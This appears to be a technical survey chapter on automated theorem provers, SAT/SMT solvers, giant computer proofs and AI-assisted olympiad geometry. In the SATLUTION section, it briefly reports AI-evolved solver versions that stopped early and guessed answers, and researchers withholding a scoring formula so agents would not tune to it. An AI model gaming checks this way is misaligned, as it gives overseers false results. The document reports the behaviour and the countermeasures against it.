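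Language models seem more useful where saturation fails. A single law may generate new equations forever, while a well-chosen stronger set of equations saturates at once. During the project, ChatGPT guessed a complete set of rewrite rules for the law x((yy)z) = xy, which settled every implication from that law once people had verified it. *ALPS* (2026) tests this ability by giving a language model a law and asking it for a set of equations. A symbolic prover then checks that the equations imply the law and that they have a model with at least two elements. If both checks pass, the law has such a model too. Proposing the law itself doesn't work, because the second check then repeats the search that doesn't terminate.

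### What first-order search leaves out

The project's questions suited Vampire unusually well because, unlike many ordinary mathematical statements, each is first-order and has one assumption, one conclusion and one operation. First-order means that "for all" ranges over elements, not over sets or functions.

First-order logic can't express "the magma is finite", because no list of first-order formulas holds in exactly the finite magmas. To find implications that hold only for finite magmas, Bolan and colleagues had to add a consequence of finiteness by hand, namely that a function from a finite set to itself is injective if and only if it is surjective. Supplying this to the provers for particular functions gave about 200 new implications, and the total eventually reached 820. One question of this type, with its mirror image, was still open in December 2025: whether x = y(x((yx)y)) implies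 x = ((xx)x)x in every finite magma. According to Brox's discussion, several people had tried it with the AI prover Aristotle and failed.

Induction is another gap. Suppose we define addition by x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y), where s(y) is the next number after y. A prover can easily derive instances such as 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, but it can't derive 0 + x = x for all x, because this doesn't follow from the two equations. To see why, we can add two extra "numbers" a and b, with s(a) = a and s(b) = b. We define x + a = b and x + b = a for every x, and let a + n = a and b + n = b for ordinary n. Both equations still hold, but 0 + a = b. Induction expresses the missing assumption that every number can be reached from 0. Šinkarovs and Rawson note that Vampire has extensions for inductively defined data, arithmetic and higher-order logic, but its core has none of these.

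For statements within first-order logic, the main obstacle is the number of derived equations. A thousand equations make about 500,000 pairs to test for overlaps, and the equations derived from those pairs are added to the list. This makes laws with eight operations much harder than laws with four. Bolan and colleagues looked for single laws that describe division in groups, and proved that 179 of their 213 candidates work. Some of these proofs took Prover9, an older prover, twenty times as long as checking all the true implications of the main project. Another 21 laws work for finite magmas. The last 13 remained undecided after searches of up to ten hours each, and the failed searches didn't show whether a proof existed.

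Provers limit the search by discarding equations. Prover9 drops those above a certain length and keeps a limited queue, which speeds up the search but can lose an equation the proof needs. The right settings are hard to guess. One result took around 10 CPU-hours to prove in a general search, and Bolan and colleagues later proved it in 0.2 seconds by changing the options. Vampire's developers needed several attempts to find settings that proved it in three seconds. Giving Vampire less time can produce a faster proof, because it switches strategies sooner.

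Different provers also solve different problems. Bolan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Vampire and Prover9 together solved about 770 problems from TPTP, the standard library of test problems for these programs. Both solved 60% of these, and each solved another 20% that the other missed. Prover9, an older and virtually abandoned program, therefore solved about 150 problems that Vampire did not. The prover E solved only one problem that Vampire had not. So it makes sense to try a second prover before concluding that a problem is hard.

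### Choosing the premises

Adding the right facts can help a search more than adding time, even when those facts already follow from the assumptions. Bolan and colleagues used Mace4, a program that searches for finite models, to look for a finite counterexample to an implication. The smallest counterexamples have 15 elements. With only the original laws, Mace4 took two and a half minutes to rule out size 10 and over seven hours on size 11. After they added some consequences of the law, such as the fact that certain multiplications never give the same result twice, size 11 took under a second. Adding one more true fact slowed the search again.

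Here a person who understood the algebra chose the facts. In a large library, software has to choose them, because a goal may need five facts out of a hundred thousand, and every irrelevant fact produces its own overlaps. This task is called premise selection. A simple selector picks facts that share rare symbols with the goal, adds the symbols in those facts to the ones it looks for, and repeats. A learned selector, such as MaLARea, uses earlier proofs to predict which facts will help.

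If a selector leaves out a necessary fact, a provable goal becomes unprovable. The prover may then correctly report that the goal doesn't follow from the facts it received, and a user who takes this as an answer to the original question will be wrong.

### Getting the question into logic

Someone also has to write the problem in the prover's language. For the project's 22 million pairs, Janota used a script that put every pair into the same form, so checking the script was enough to know that the translations were right. Longer statements are easier to get wrong. Consider the rule "if all the signals are green, the train may leave". The correct formula is

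(∀x Green(x)) → Leave.

It is easy to write

∀x (Green(x) → Leave)

by mistake, which means that any one green signal is enough. With one green signal and one red, a sound prover derives from the second formula that the train may leave. Each step of its proof is valid.

Bolan and colleagues made mistakes of this kind. Prover9 treats a variable without a quantifier as ranging over the whole formula, regardless of brackets, so copying correct formulas into a longer one changed their meaning and led to false proofs of the open question about finite magmas. A similar mistake is possible with Vampire.

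Translating such a proof back into Lean should expose the mistake, because the Lean version of the law is right and the proof won't check against it. There is no such safeguard when a language model translates an English argument into logic for a prover, because the translation is the only formal version of the question. If the model writes a malformed formula, the prover reports an error and the model can try again. If it puts a quantifier in the wrong place, the prover answers a different question without reporting an error. The same happens if the model leaves out a fact that the English argument leaves unstated, such as that a poodle is a dog, and the prover reports that the conclusion doesn't follow.

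One way to look for these errors is to test the translation on cases with known answers, as AlphaProof Nexus had to do with the opening terms of each integer sequence. In the train example, a case with one red signal would reveal the misplaced quantifier. But someone has to think of that case, and the faulty translation would pass a test with only green signals.

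## SAT and SMT solvers: Pythagorean triples and Amazon's access policies

Vampire's search may never end, because first-order logic is only semi-decidable. SAT solvers work in propositional logic, where a program can always reach an answer. Given a formula built from true-or-false variables, they either find values that make it true or prove that none exist. The time this takes varies widely. Amazon uses solvers of this family to answer questions about its customers' security settings in a fraction of a second, while one proof about colouring whole numbers took about 50 years of processor time.

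### Guess, propagate, learn

A SAT solver reads its formula as a list of clauses. A clause is a list of options, at least one of which must hold. Here are four clauses about two variables:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

The solver starts with a guess, say that a is true. Clause 3 then forces b to be true, because its other option is false. This step is called propagation. Now both options in clause 4 are false, which is a conflict. The solver traces the conflict to its guess and adds "not a" as a fifth clause. With a false, clause 1 forces b to be true and clause 2 fails. No guess is left to undo, so the formula has no solution.

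Learning the clause "not a" saves work when the solver has also guessed other variables. Suppose it had first guessed values for three unrelated variables. Without the learned clause, it could reach the same conflict again for each of their eight combinations.

The learned clauses also make up the certificate. In this example, the certificate has two lines, "not a" and the empty clause, which has no options and so can't hold. To check a learned clause, a program assumes that it is false and propagates, without any guessing. For "not a", this means assuming that a is true, which makes clauses 3 and 4 conflict, so "not a" follows.

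### Adding arithmetic

An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") combines a SAT solver with procedures for particular subjects, such as arithmetic or strings of text. The best known are Z3 and cvc5. Suppose the solver must find x and y, both at least 0, such that x + y ≤ 3 and either x ≥ 4 or y ≥ 4. The SAT part treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and first tries making x ≥ 4 true. The arithmetic part adds x ≥ 4 to y ≥ 0 and gets x + y ≥ 4, which contradicts x + y ≤ 3. The SAT part then adds a clause that forbids this combination. The same happens with y ≥ 4, so there is no solution.

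Lean's `omega` tactic also looks for contradictions among linear conditions, but only for whole numbers. It negates the goal, adds it to the assumptions and uses three main steps:

- It checks divisibility. The equation 2x + 1 = 2y has no solution because one side is odd and the other is even.
- It rounds bounds. From 3x ≥ 4 it gets x ≥ 2, and from 3x ≤ 5 it gets x ≤ 1. These contradict each other, although x = 1.5 satisfies both original conditions.
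- It eliminates variables by combining their lower and upper bounds. From y + 1 ≤ x and x ≤ z, it gets y + 1 ≤ z, which no longer mentions x.

Elimination can lose information when the variables have coefficients larger than 1. For example, x = y = 1.5 satisfies 27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45 and −10 ≤ 7x − 9y ≤ 4, but no whole numbers do. The pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2) come closest, with 7x − 9y equal to 5 and −11. William Pugh's omega method, published in 1991, includes a further step that splits such problems into cases. Lean's `omega` omits this step, so it can miss proofs here that the full method would find.

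### Who can read the exam

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage and computing over the internet. Its customers write policies that control who can use their data. A policy is a list of "allow" and "deny" statements, and a request succeeds if some statement allows it and none denies it. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, Amazon's policy checker.

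One of their examples compares two policies for a university course. Under policy X, students can read the exam, and teaching assistants can read the exam and the answers. Under policy Y, everyone can read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. To find out whether X allows anything that Y forbids, Zelkova uses an SMT solver to search for a request that satisfies the formula for X but not the one for Y. Every request that X allows is for a file in the course folder. Y forbids such a request only when a student is trying to read the answers, which X doesn't allow. The solver therefore finds no such request, which proves that X is no more permissive than Y.

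The reverse question has a different answer, because Y lets a stranger read the class roster, which Y's author probably didn't intend. A customer testing a few requests by hand could miss this, but the solver covers every possible request at once.

These questions are easy to answer because the policy language lacks most of the features that make programs hard to analyse. It has no loops, and it can compare numbers but not add or multiply them. Each question concerns a single request, with a user, an action, a file and perhaps some conditions such as a network address. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to translate the policies. It runs three solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. At the five cents per core-hour assumed in earlier sections, a typical question would cost less than a thousandth of a cent.

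The worst case is still very hard because policies can contain wildcards, which make the problem PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast for such problems. Backes and colleagues give a tiny example that both Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, failed to solve. The question is whether any string matches ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b, where \* stands for any run of characters. No string does, because the first \* in the second pattern can cover the extra b and whatever follows it.

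Amazon's engineers responded by writing a third solver just for such patterns. It translates each pattern into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time, and it always finishes. In a test on two million property checks, this solver was the fastest only 525 times, often on checks where the other two would never have stopped. If no solver finishes in time, Zelkova returns "unknown".

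Zelkova's speed therefore comes partly from the choice of questions. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) discuss a less suitable question in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*. Zelkova treats a policy as public if, among other conditions, it admits more than a certain number of internet addresses. SMT solvers are designed to find one solution rather than count them, and the count was difficult to express in a form that all of Zelkova's solvers support.

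AWS also uses this approach in other tools. According to Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, cvc5 now handles about a billion solver calls a day across AWS. Some come from the policy tools, and others from a service that checks natural-language text against an organization's rules.

### Splitting Pythagorean triples into a million cases

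A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for determining whether all the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a whole triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that they can't. Such a division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

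The translation into logic gives each number one variable, which is true if the number is in the first group. For each triple, one clause requires at least one of the three numbers to be in the first group, and another requires at least one to be in the second. The program that writes the formula has 19 lines, so a person can check it. After simplification, the formula for the numbers 1 to 7,825 has 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses.

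An ordinary SAT solver is poor at problems of this size because it bases its guesses on recent conflicts and rarely divides the whole problem well. Heule and colleagues therefore used a method called cube-and-conquer. A first program picked a number whose placement would simplify the formula a lot, and created one case for each group the number could go in. It kept splitting each case on further numbers until the case had enough short clauses left. This gave a million cases, each with between 12 and 49 numbers already placed. The program split each of these again, and an ordinary solver solved the resulting cases.

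The choice of numbers to split on greatly affected the computing time. Heule and colleagues estimated that the job would take about 300,000 CPU-hours with the program's standard rules. They adjusted the rules by hand for this problem and finished in about 35,000 CPU-hours. Because the cases are independent, 800 cores could work on them at once, and the whole computation took about two days.

The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, far too much to share. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file of the cases, which anyone can use to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 CPU-hours. Checking the proof takes about 16,000 more. The checker also has to confirm that the million cases cover every possibility, which is easy because the cases come from a tree of two-way splits.

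The proof gives a person very little understanding of why the theorem is true, although its last step is simple. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't join either group. But the only known way to show that the pairs must be divided like this is the huge search. Heule and colleagues ask whether the theorem has a proof that people could read, and nobody knows.

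### Schur number five

The next proof was about ten times larger. It concerned colouring the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on so that a, b and c are never all the same colour when a + b = c. With two colours you can get only as far as 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. But 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue because 2 + 3 = 5.

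Schur number k is the largest n for which the numbers 1 to n can be coloured with k colours so that no equation a + b = c has a, b and c all the same colour. The first four are 1, 4, 13 and 44. Heule (2017) proved in *Schur Number Five* that the fifth is 160. A solver can find a valid colouring of the numbers up to 160 in less than a minute, but proving that there is none for 161 took over 14 CPU-years.

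Heule again split the problem into cases, this time about 10.3 million. Ordinary rules for choosing splits favour numbers that create many short clauses. Most of these come from the clauses that forbid sums, which vastly outnumber the ones that give every number a colour. Heule used a new rule that gave more weight to the rarer clauses. Initial experiments suggested that the work would take many decades of CPU time without it. More splitting also saves time on a single core, up to a point. One sample case ran fastest when divided into about 10,000 pieces, and much less or much more splitting was slower.

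| | Pythagorean triples (2016) | Schur number five (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the first split | 1,000,000 | 10,330,615 |
| Solving | 35,000 CPU-hours | 123,000 CPU-hours |
| Certificate work | 16,000 CPU-hours | 316,000 CPU-hours |
| Size of the proof | almost 200 terabytes | 2.18 petabytes, compressed |
| Compute at five cents per CPU-hour | about $2,600 | about $22,000 |

Producing and checking the certificate for Schur number five took about two and a half times as much CPU time as finding the solution. Heule first converted the solver's proof into a more detailed format, which took 20.5 CPU-years, and then checked it in 15.6. This allowed him to use a checking program that is formally proved correct in the proof assistant ACL2. The main part that must still be trusted is about a dozen lines of code that write the original formula. Checking can now add 150% to the solving time,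 and in Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholar solves century-old problem with automated reasoning*, Heule names an overhead of around 10% as a worthwhile goal.

The colours are interchangeable, so a plain search would explore each colouring 120 times. Heule added clauses that fix an order for the colours. A programmer could easily make a mistake in these clauses, so the certificate includes a separate proof that if a solution exists, at least one satisfies them. That proof takes about a million steps, which is tiny compared with the rest.

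Heule thinks that Schur number six may be beyond any computational method. Progress comes from finding longer colourings, which is the easier part of the problem. *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number* (2026) gives a colouring that reaches 537, one more than the previous record. A computer can check it in well under a second because it has only 72,092 sums to test.

### Pigeons, holes and the length of proofs

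Some simple facts have no short proof of the kind that SAT solvers produce. If you put n + 1 pigeons into n holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. The SAT encoding has a variable for each pair of pigeon and hole, which is true if that pigeon is in that hole. With 10 holes there are 110 variables and 561 clauses. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof of this fact grows exponentially with n. Every clause a standard solver learns follows by resolution, so better guesses or a faster computer can't avoid the growth.

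This is a limit of resolution and not of proof in general. Count the pigeons, using 1 for true and 0 for false. Each pigeon is in at least one hole, so the variables add up to at least n + 1. Each hole has at most one pigeon, so they add up to at most n. A solver that can add inequalities needs only this one contradiction. In Lean, a single library theorem about finite sets covers every n:

```lean
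theorem pigeonhole (n : ℕ) (f : Fin (n + 1) → Fin n) :
    ∃ i j, i ≠ j ∧ f i = f j :=
  Fintype.exists_ne_map_eq_of_card_lt f (by simp)
```

Here `f` assigns one of n holes to each of n + 1 pigeons, and the theorem is that two different pigeons share a hole.

Short proofs also exist within propositional logic if the proof can define new variables. Suppose the last pigeon is removed, and any other pigeon in the last hole moves to the hole this frees. The new variables describe the resulting arrangement, which gives the same problem with one pigeon and one hole fewer. Repeating this leads to two pigeons and one hole, an immediate contradiction. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that proofs of this type stay short. DRAT, the standard certificate format for SAT solvers, allows such definitions and, as Heule and colleagues explain, is as powerful as resolution with new variables, up to a polynomial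 factor in length. But a solver still has to find useful definitions, which standard solvers rarely do.

Linear integer arithmetic with the quantifiers "for all" and "there is" has a harder limit. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every algorithm for it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. A doubly exponential function such as 2^(2ⁿ) grows from 16 at n = 2 to over 4 billion at n = 5. The limit applies to the whole class of statements, so changing the proof system can't avoid it, but restricting the class can. Without quantifiers, the problem is NP-complete, like SAT. These are worst cases, and a particular statement can be far easier. Both of the giant proofs were completed even though SAT is NP-complete.

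### Proofs that break after harmless edits

Programmers also use SMT solvers to verify software. They write a program with a specification, a tool turns these into thousands of SMT queries, and the solver has to prove each one. These queries contain many "for all" statements, and the solver has to choose which instances to try. Renaming a variable can make a proof that used to work fail.

In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in 17,043 queries from six verification projects. They reordered the assumptions, renamed symbols or changed the solver's random seed, none of which affects what is provable. For each kind of change, they tested 60 versions of each query. Broadly speaking, they called a query unstable if the solver proved between 5% and 95% of the versions within a minute. With the newest solver version they tested, 2.6% of the queries were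 unstable, and the share reached 5.0% in one project. Upgrading the solver often made projects less stable.

A large project needs every query to pass, so even a rate of 2.6% can be a problem. In a project with 5,000 queries, 2.6% is 130. If a change affected all 130, and each independently had a 10% chance of failing, the chance that none failed would be 0.9¹³⁰, or about one in a million.

The solver usually fails because it tries too many instances of a "for all" statement and runs out of time, or tries too few and gives up. In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues found that a single statement caused the instability in 61% of the unstable queries they studied. In one case it was a function from an unrelated part of the code. Their tool compares a successful run with a failed one, looks for statements that the solver used too much or too little, and tests small changes to the query.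 It repaired 70% of 615 unstable queries.

Attempts to prevent instability have had mixed results. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, traced 78% of the instability to irrelevant facts in the query. Removing them before the solver started reduced instability by 29% for Z3 and 41% for cvc5. Another group rewrote queries into a standard form that harmless edits would not change. According to the *Cazamariposas* paper, this reduced instability by 20% on one project, increased it by 76% on another, and increased it slightly overall.

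The share of unstable queries also depends on the verification tool. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) tested projects written in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. All 363 queries in one project were stable, and another project had 5 unstable queries out of 1,472. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) tested other uses of Z3 and cvc5 in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, with 60,000 reordered queries. In each group of randomly chosen queries, at most 9% were unstable. Among hard queries from a method that searches programs for reachable errors, 29% were unstable with Z3. A query counted as hard if at least one solver had timed out on it. Unstable queries are more likely to time out in any given run, so selecting hard queries this way probably raises the figure.

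Evans and colleagues estimate that always choosing the best order for the assumptions could cut Z3's average time on those hard queries by as much as 38%. Nobody yet has a good way to predict the best order.

Instability makes symbolic provers less reliable because an unstable query can miss a proof, though it won't produce a false one. The problem comes from rerunning the search after each edit. A project that stored certificates could recheck an unchanged statement without searching, but an edited statement would need a new or repaired certificate. Lean proofs have a similar problem when the library changes, as the maintenance of the Fermat proof showed.

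### Language models that improve the solvers

If a language model solved a SAT problem by itself, its solution would be easy to check. To prove that a problem has no solution, however, the model would have to find a short argument or write out a certificate. The proof about Pythagorean triples is almost 200 terabytes long. At about four characters per token, that is 50 trillion tokens, nearly 400 times the output of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. Even at $1 per million tokens, writing it would cost $50 million, compared with about $2,600 for the solver and the checker. To compete, a model would need a fundamentally shorter proof, which may not exist.

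It makes more sense to have models improve the solver's code. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this, SATLUTION. It started from five human-written solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another edited the code, which runs to tens of thousands of lines. The system then ran the new solver on all 400 problems from the 2024 contest, using 800 computers for about an hour, and gave the results to the models for the next cycle.

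After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the resulting solvers on problems from the 2025 competition, which the system had not used. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems, while the human-designed winner solved 334 on the same machines. Yu and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and their solvers were not official entries. The winner had solved 327 in the official contest, which used different hardware.

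The gain of 13 problems is modest, and the models built on decades of human work. But new solvers compete over small margins, and these agents improved theirs without an expert in SAT solving directing each change. If each of the 800 computers counted as one core, the testing would have cost about $2,800 at five cents per core-hour. Computers with more cores would cost proportionally more, and the estimate excludes the models' tokens. Using the finished solver adds no further language model costs.

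The models made many mistakes. Eleven solver versions crashed on some problems, four failed the correctness tests and nine were much slower than before. An earlier trial without fixed rules went worse, with seven failures and eight much slower solvers in 20 cycles. Some of its versions stopped early and guessed that a formula had a solution. Yu and colleagues therefore let the system score a version only after it had passed strict tests. A program checked the values in any solution the version reported, and a separate checker had to accept its DRAT proof if it reported that no solution existed.

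They also withheld the competition's own scoring formula for the first 33 cycles, because they worried that the agents would tune the code to it. Giving the agents the number of problems solved as the main measure led the solvers to get better at proving that no solution exists, while a main measure that included speed led them to get better at finding solutions.

An error in SATLUTION's code can make the solver slow or keep it from finding an answer, but checking the certificate prevents a wrong answer. Lean gives the same protection to a model that writes proofs. SATLUTION's models, however, write the search program once, and it can then run on any number of problems without them.

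## Olympiad geometry and polynomial inequalities

Besides improving a solver's code, a language model can help a symbolic method with a single problem by guessing an object that the method can't easily find. In plane geometry this is usually an extra point in the diagram, and for polynomial inequalities it can be a list of squares. The rest of the proof uses symbolic rules, so a bad guess mostly wastes the time spent trying it.

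### Why a geometry engine gets stuck

A deduction engine for plane geometry starts from the facts of a problem, such as "AB = AC" or "D, E and F lie on one line", and applies a fixed list of rules. One such rule is that two lines perpendicular to a third are parallel. Each new fact may allow other rules to apply, and the engine continues until no rule gives anything new.

These rules are poor at chasing angles through a diagram, so the engine also does algebra. It writes each equality between angles as a linear equation and derives the consequences. For example, a − b = b − c gives a + c = 2b, and d − c = a − d gives a + c = 2d, so b = d. Taking logarithms turns equal ratios of lengths into linear equations too.

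The engine can only derive facts about points that are already in the diagram. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. With only A, B and C, the engine in Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, runs out of new facts without a proof. If you add D, the midpoint of BC, the proof is short:

1. BD = DC, because D is the midpoint.
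2. AB = AC by assumption, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. Their sides are equal in pairs, so the triangles are congruent.
3. The angles ABD and ACD are therefore equal. Since D lies on BC, they are the triangle's angles at B and C.

Geometers call D an auxiliary point. Whether a proof needs one depends on the rules. Pappus of Alexandria proved the same theorem without D by comparing triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB, and an engine that allowed this comparison would prove the theorem immediately. But hard problems still need auxiliary points under any practical list of rules, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

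### AlphaGeometry

Trinh and colleagues' system, AlphaGeometry, uses a language model to choose the points. The symbolic engine runs first. If it fails to prove the goal, the model proposes a point and the engine runs again on the larger diagram. This repeats until the engine proves the goal or the search reaches its limit. The system keeps the 512 most promising sets of points, and the model generates 32 ways to extend each, for up to 16 rounds.

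Few geometry proofs exist in machine-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues made their own training data. They generated random diagrams, let the engine derive what it could, and traced each derived fact back to the points its proof needed. Any auxiliary point, meaning one that the proof used but the fact itself didn't depend on, became an example of a useful construction. This produced 100 million theorems, 9 million of them with auxiliary points. Generating them took 100,000 CPU workers 72 hours, which would cost about $360,000 at the five cents per core-hour assumed in earlier sections.

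AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), close to the 25.9 that an average gold medallist would solve. Its symbolic engine solved 14 on its own and 18 with construction rules written by people.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong. A step in its proof of 2020's Problem 1 assumed, without proof, that three points lie on a line. The language model only proposes points, so the error came from the symbolic engine. AlphaGeometry has no kernel to catch such a mistake, and its engine also takes some facts from a numerical diagram, such as that three points are not on one line. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that Lean was not a practical alternative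 when Google DeepMind built these systems, because Mathlib's gaps in topics such as incircles and congruence made many problems impractical even to state.

### AlphaGeometry 2

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, improved every part of AlphaGeometry. AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 problems, and 42 of the 50 in a larger set covering every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024. The original solved 27 of the 50, and an average gold medallist would solve 40.9. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved that year's Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement.

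The new engine is over 300 times faster than the old one. On 25 problems that it can't solve without extra points, it finishes in about 3.4 seconds instead of nearly 20 minutes. It can also handle two names for the same point, which allows a common olympiad trick. Suppose lines a and b meet at X and you want to prove that X lies on a circle. It may be easier to define X′ as a point where a meets the circle and prove that X′ lies on b. Since a and b meet only once, X′ is X. The model has to propose X′, and the engine then completes the proof.

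The formal language still can't express six of the 50 problems, because they involve inequalities or a variable number of points. The system tried the other two unsolved problems and failed. People did part of the translation into the formal language, and Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 expressible problems.

### How much the model contributes

AlphaGeometry's score looked like a triumph of the trained model, partly because the symbolic methods it was compared with were weak. One of these was Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün developed in the 1970s. It replaces the diagram with coordinates and the theorem with polynomial equations. For the isosceles triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The assumption AB = AC becomes

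x² + y² = (x − c)² + y², or c(2x − c) = 0.

The angles at B and C have tangents y/x and y/(c − x), which are equal when y(2x − c) = 0. The assumption gives c(2x − c) = 0, so the angles are equal as long as c is not 0, that is, as long as B and C are different points. Wu's method produces such side conditions automatically, and here it needs no auxiliary point.

Trinh and colleagues credited Wu's method with solving 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* and solved 15, although their software couldn't express four of the problems. A laptop with 16 GB of memory solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each and the other in three minutes. On the rest, it ran out of memory within five minutes. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 problems without a language model. AlphaGeometry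 had failed to solve two of the problems that Wu's method solved.

Duan and colleagues then removed the model and placed the points by other means. Their engine averaged 1.75 seconds per problem, about 24 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's on the same machine. When they added points at random, it solved 25 of the 30 problems. Their full system, HAGeo, calculates the coordinates of possible midpoints, reflections and intersections, and chooses from those that lie on an additional line or circle in the diagram, much as a person with an accurate drawing might notice that three lines seem to meet. HAGeo solved 28 problems, and an IMO gold medallist checked its proofs by hand.

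| System | Solved (of 30) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | ordinary processors |
| Wu's method and that engine | 21 | a laptop, 5 minutes per problem |
| AlphaGeometry | 24, after the correction | 4 GPU workers and a shared pool of 10,000 processor workers |
| Random points, faster engine | 25 | 64 cores, 1.5 hours |
| HAGeo | 28 | 64 cores, 1.5 hours |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | Google's TPU chips and processors |

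Duan and colleagues do not make fully clear whether the 1.5 hours applies to each problem or to all 30. Their settings for AlphaGeometry imply that it applies to each problem, since 8,192 engine runs of 43 seconds each take about 1.5 hours on 64 cores. On that reading, HAGeo costs at most $4.80 per problem at five cents per core-hour. It solved the 2024 and 2025 olympiad problems it tried in under 20 seconds each.

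These results suggest that the original model mainly made up for a slow engine, since random points did as well with a faster one. A better model still helps, but on these 30 problems AlphaGeometry 2 solves only five more than random points and two more than HAGeo. AlphaGeometry 2 also relies heavily on search. Its models solved 2 of the 26 problems that need auxiliary points when they gave only their most likely answer, and 9 with 32 varied samples.

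The model may matter more on harder problems. Duan and colleagues collected 409 problems rated from 1 to 7 for difficulty. HAGeo solved 287 of them with 8,192 attempts per problem, but only 9 of the 65 rated 5 or higher. AlphaGeometry solved 177, including 2 of those 65, though they ran it with a much smaller search than the original. They did not test AlphaGeometry 2 on this set or HAGeo on the 50 olympiad problems, so nobody can yet compare the two systems where a comparison would be most informative.

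More capable models also need less special training. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, in which a general reasoning model proposes points and intermediate claims and responds to the engine's results, often more than 200 times per problem. It solved 44 of the 50 problems after training on 13,000 examples, compared with 300 million for AlphaGeometry 2. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a hybrid that used a smaller model fine-tuned on 100,000 examples. It solved 22 of the 30 problems, fewer than Duan and colleagues solved by adding random points.

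Olympiad geometry no longer needs a special engine. In early 2025, the reasoning models that Chervonyi and colleagues tested solved none of the 50 problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that general models had reached gold-medal level with prose proofs by that July. The Lean loop h1 later proved every problem on an IMO paper. Special engines are still useful on the problems they can handle, because they are faster and probably cheaper.

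### Sums of squares

The simplest way to prove that a polynomial is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares. For example,

a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca = ½[(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)²].

The right-hand side can't be negative, so neither can the left. Anyone can check the identity by expanding the squares, and so can Lean:

```lean
example (a b c : ℝ) : 0 ≤ a^2 + b^2 + c^2 - a*b - b*c - c*a := by
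  have h : a^2 + b^2 + c^2 - a*b - b*c - c*a
      = ((a - b)^2 + (b - c)^2 + (c - a)^2) / 2 := by ring
  rw [h]
  positivity
```

`ring` checks the identity, and `positivity` proves that a sum of squares divided by 2 is at least 0. The squares are a certificate, like the multipliers that prove a set of linear inequalities contradictory.

To find the squares, you first list the monomials (products of variables, such as x² or xy) that may appear inside them. Then you write the polynomial as a weighted sum of products of pairs from the list. Zuo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations*, give the example

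2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴,

with the monomials x², y² and xy. There is one choice to make, because x²y² is both x² times y² and xy times xy. If you put the whole −1 on (xy)², the table of weights has a negative weight on a square and can't give a sum of squares. If you put 5 on (xy)² and −6 on x² · y², it does:

½(2x² + xy − 3y²)² + ½(3xy + y²)².

In larger problems there are many such choices, and the usual tool for making them is semidefinite programming, a kind of numerical optimization. A polynomial of degree 2d in n variables can need every monomial up to degree d, and there are C(n + d, d) of these. The table has one weight for each pair:

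| Variables | Degree | Monomials | Different weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 55 |
| 3 | 8 | 35 | 630 |
| 10 | 4 | 66 | 2,211 |
| 10 | 8 | 1,001 | 501,501 |

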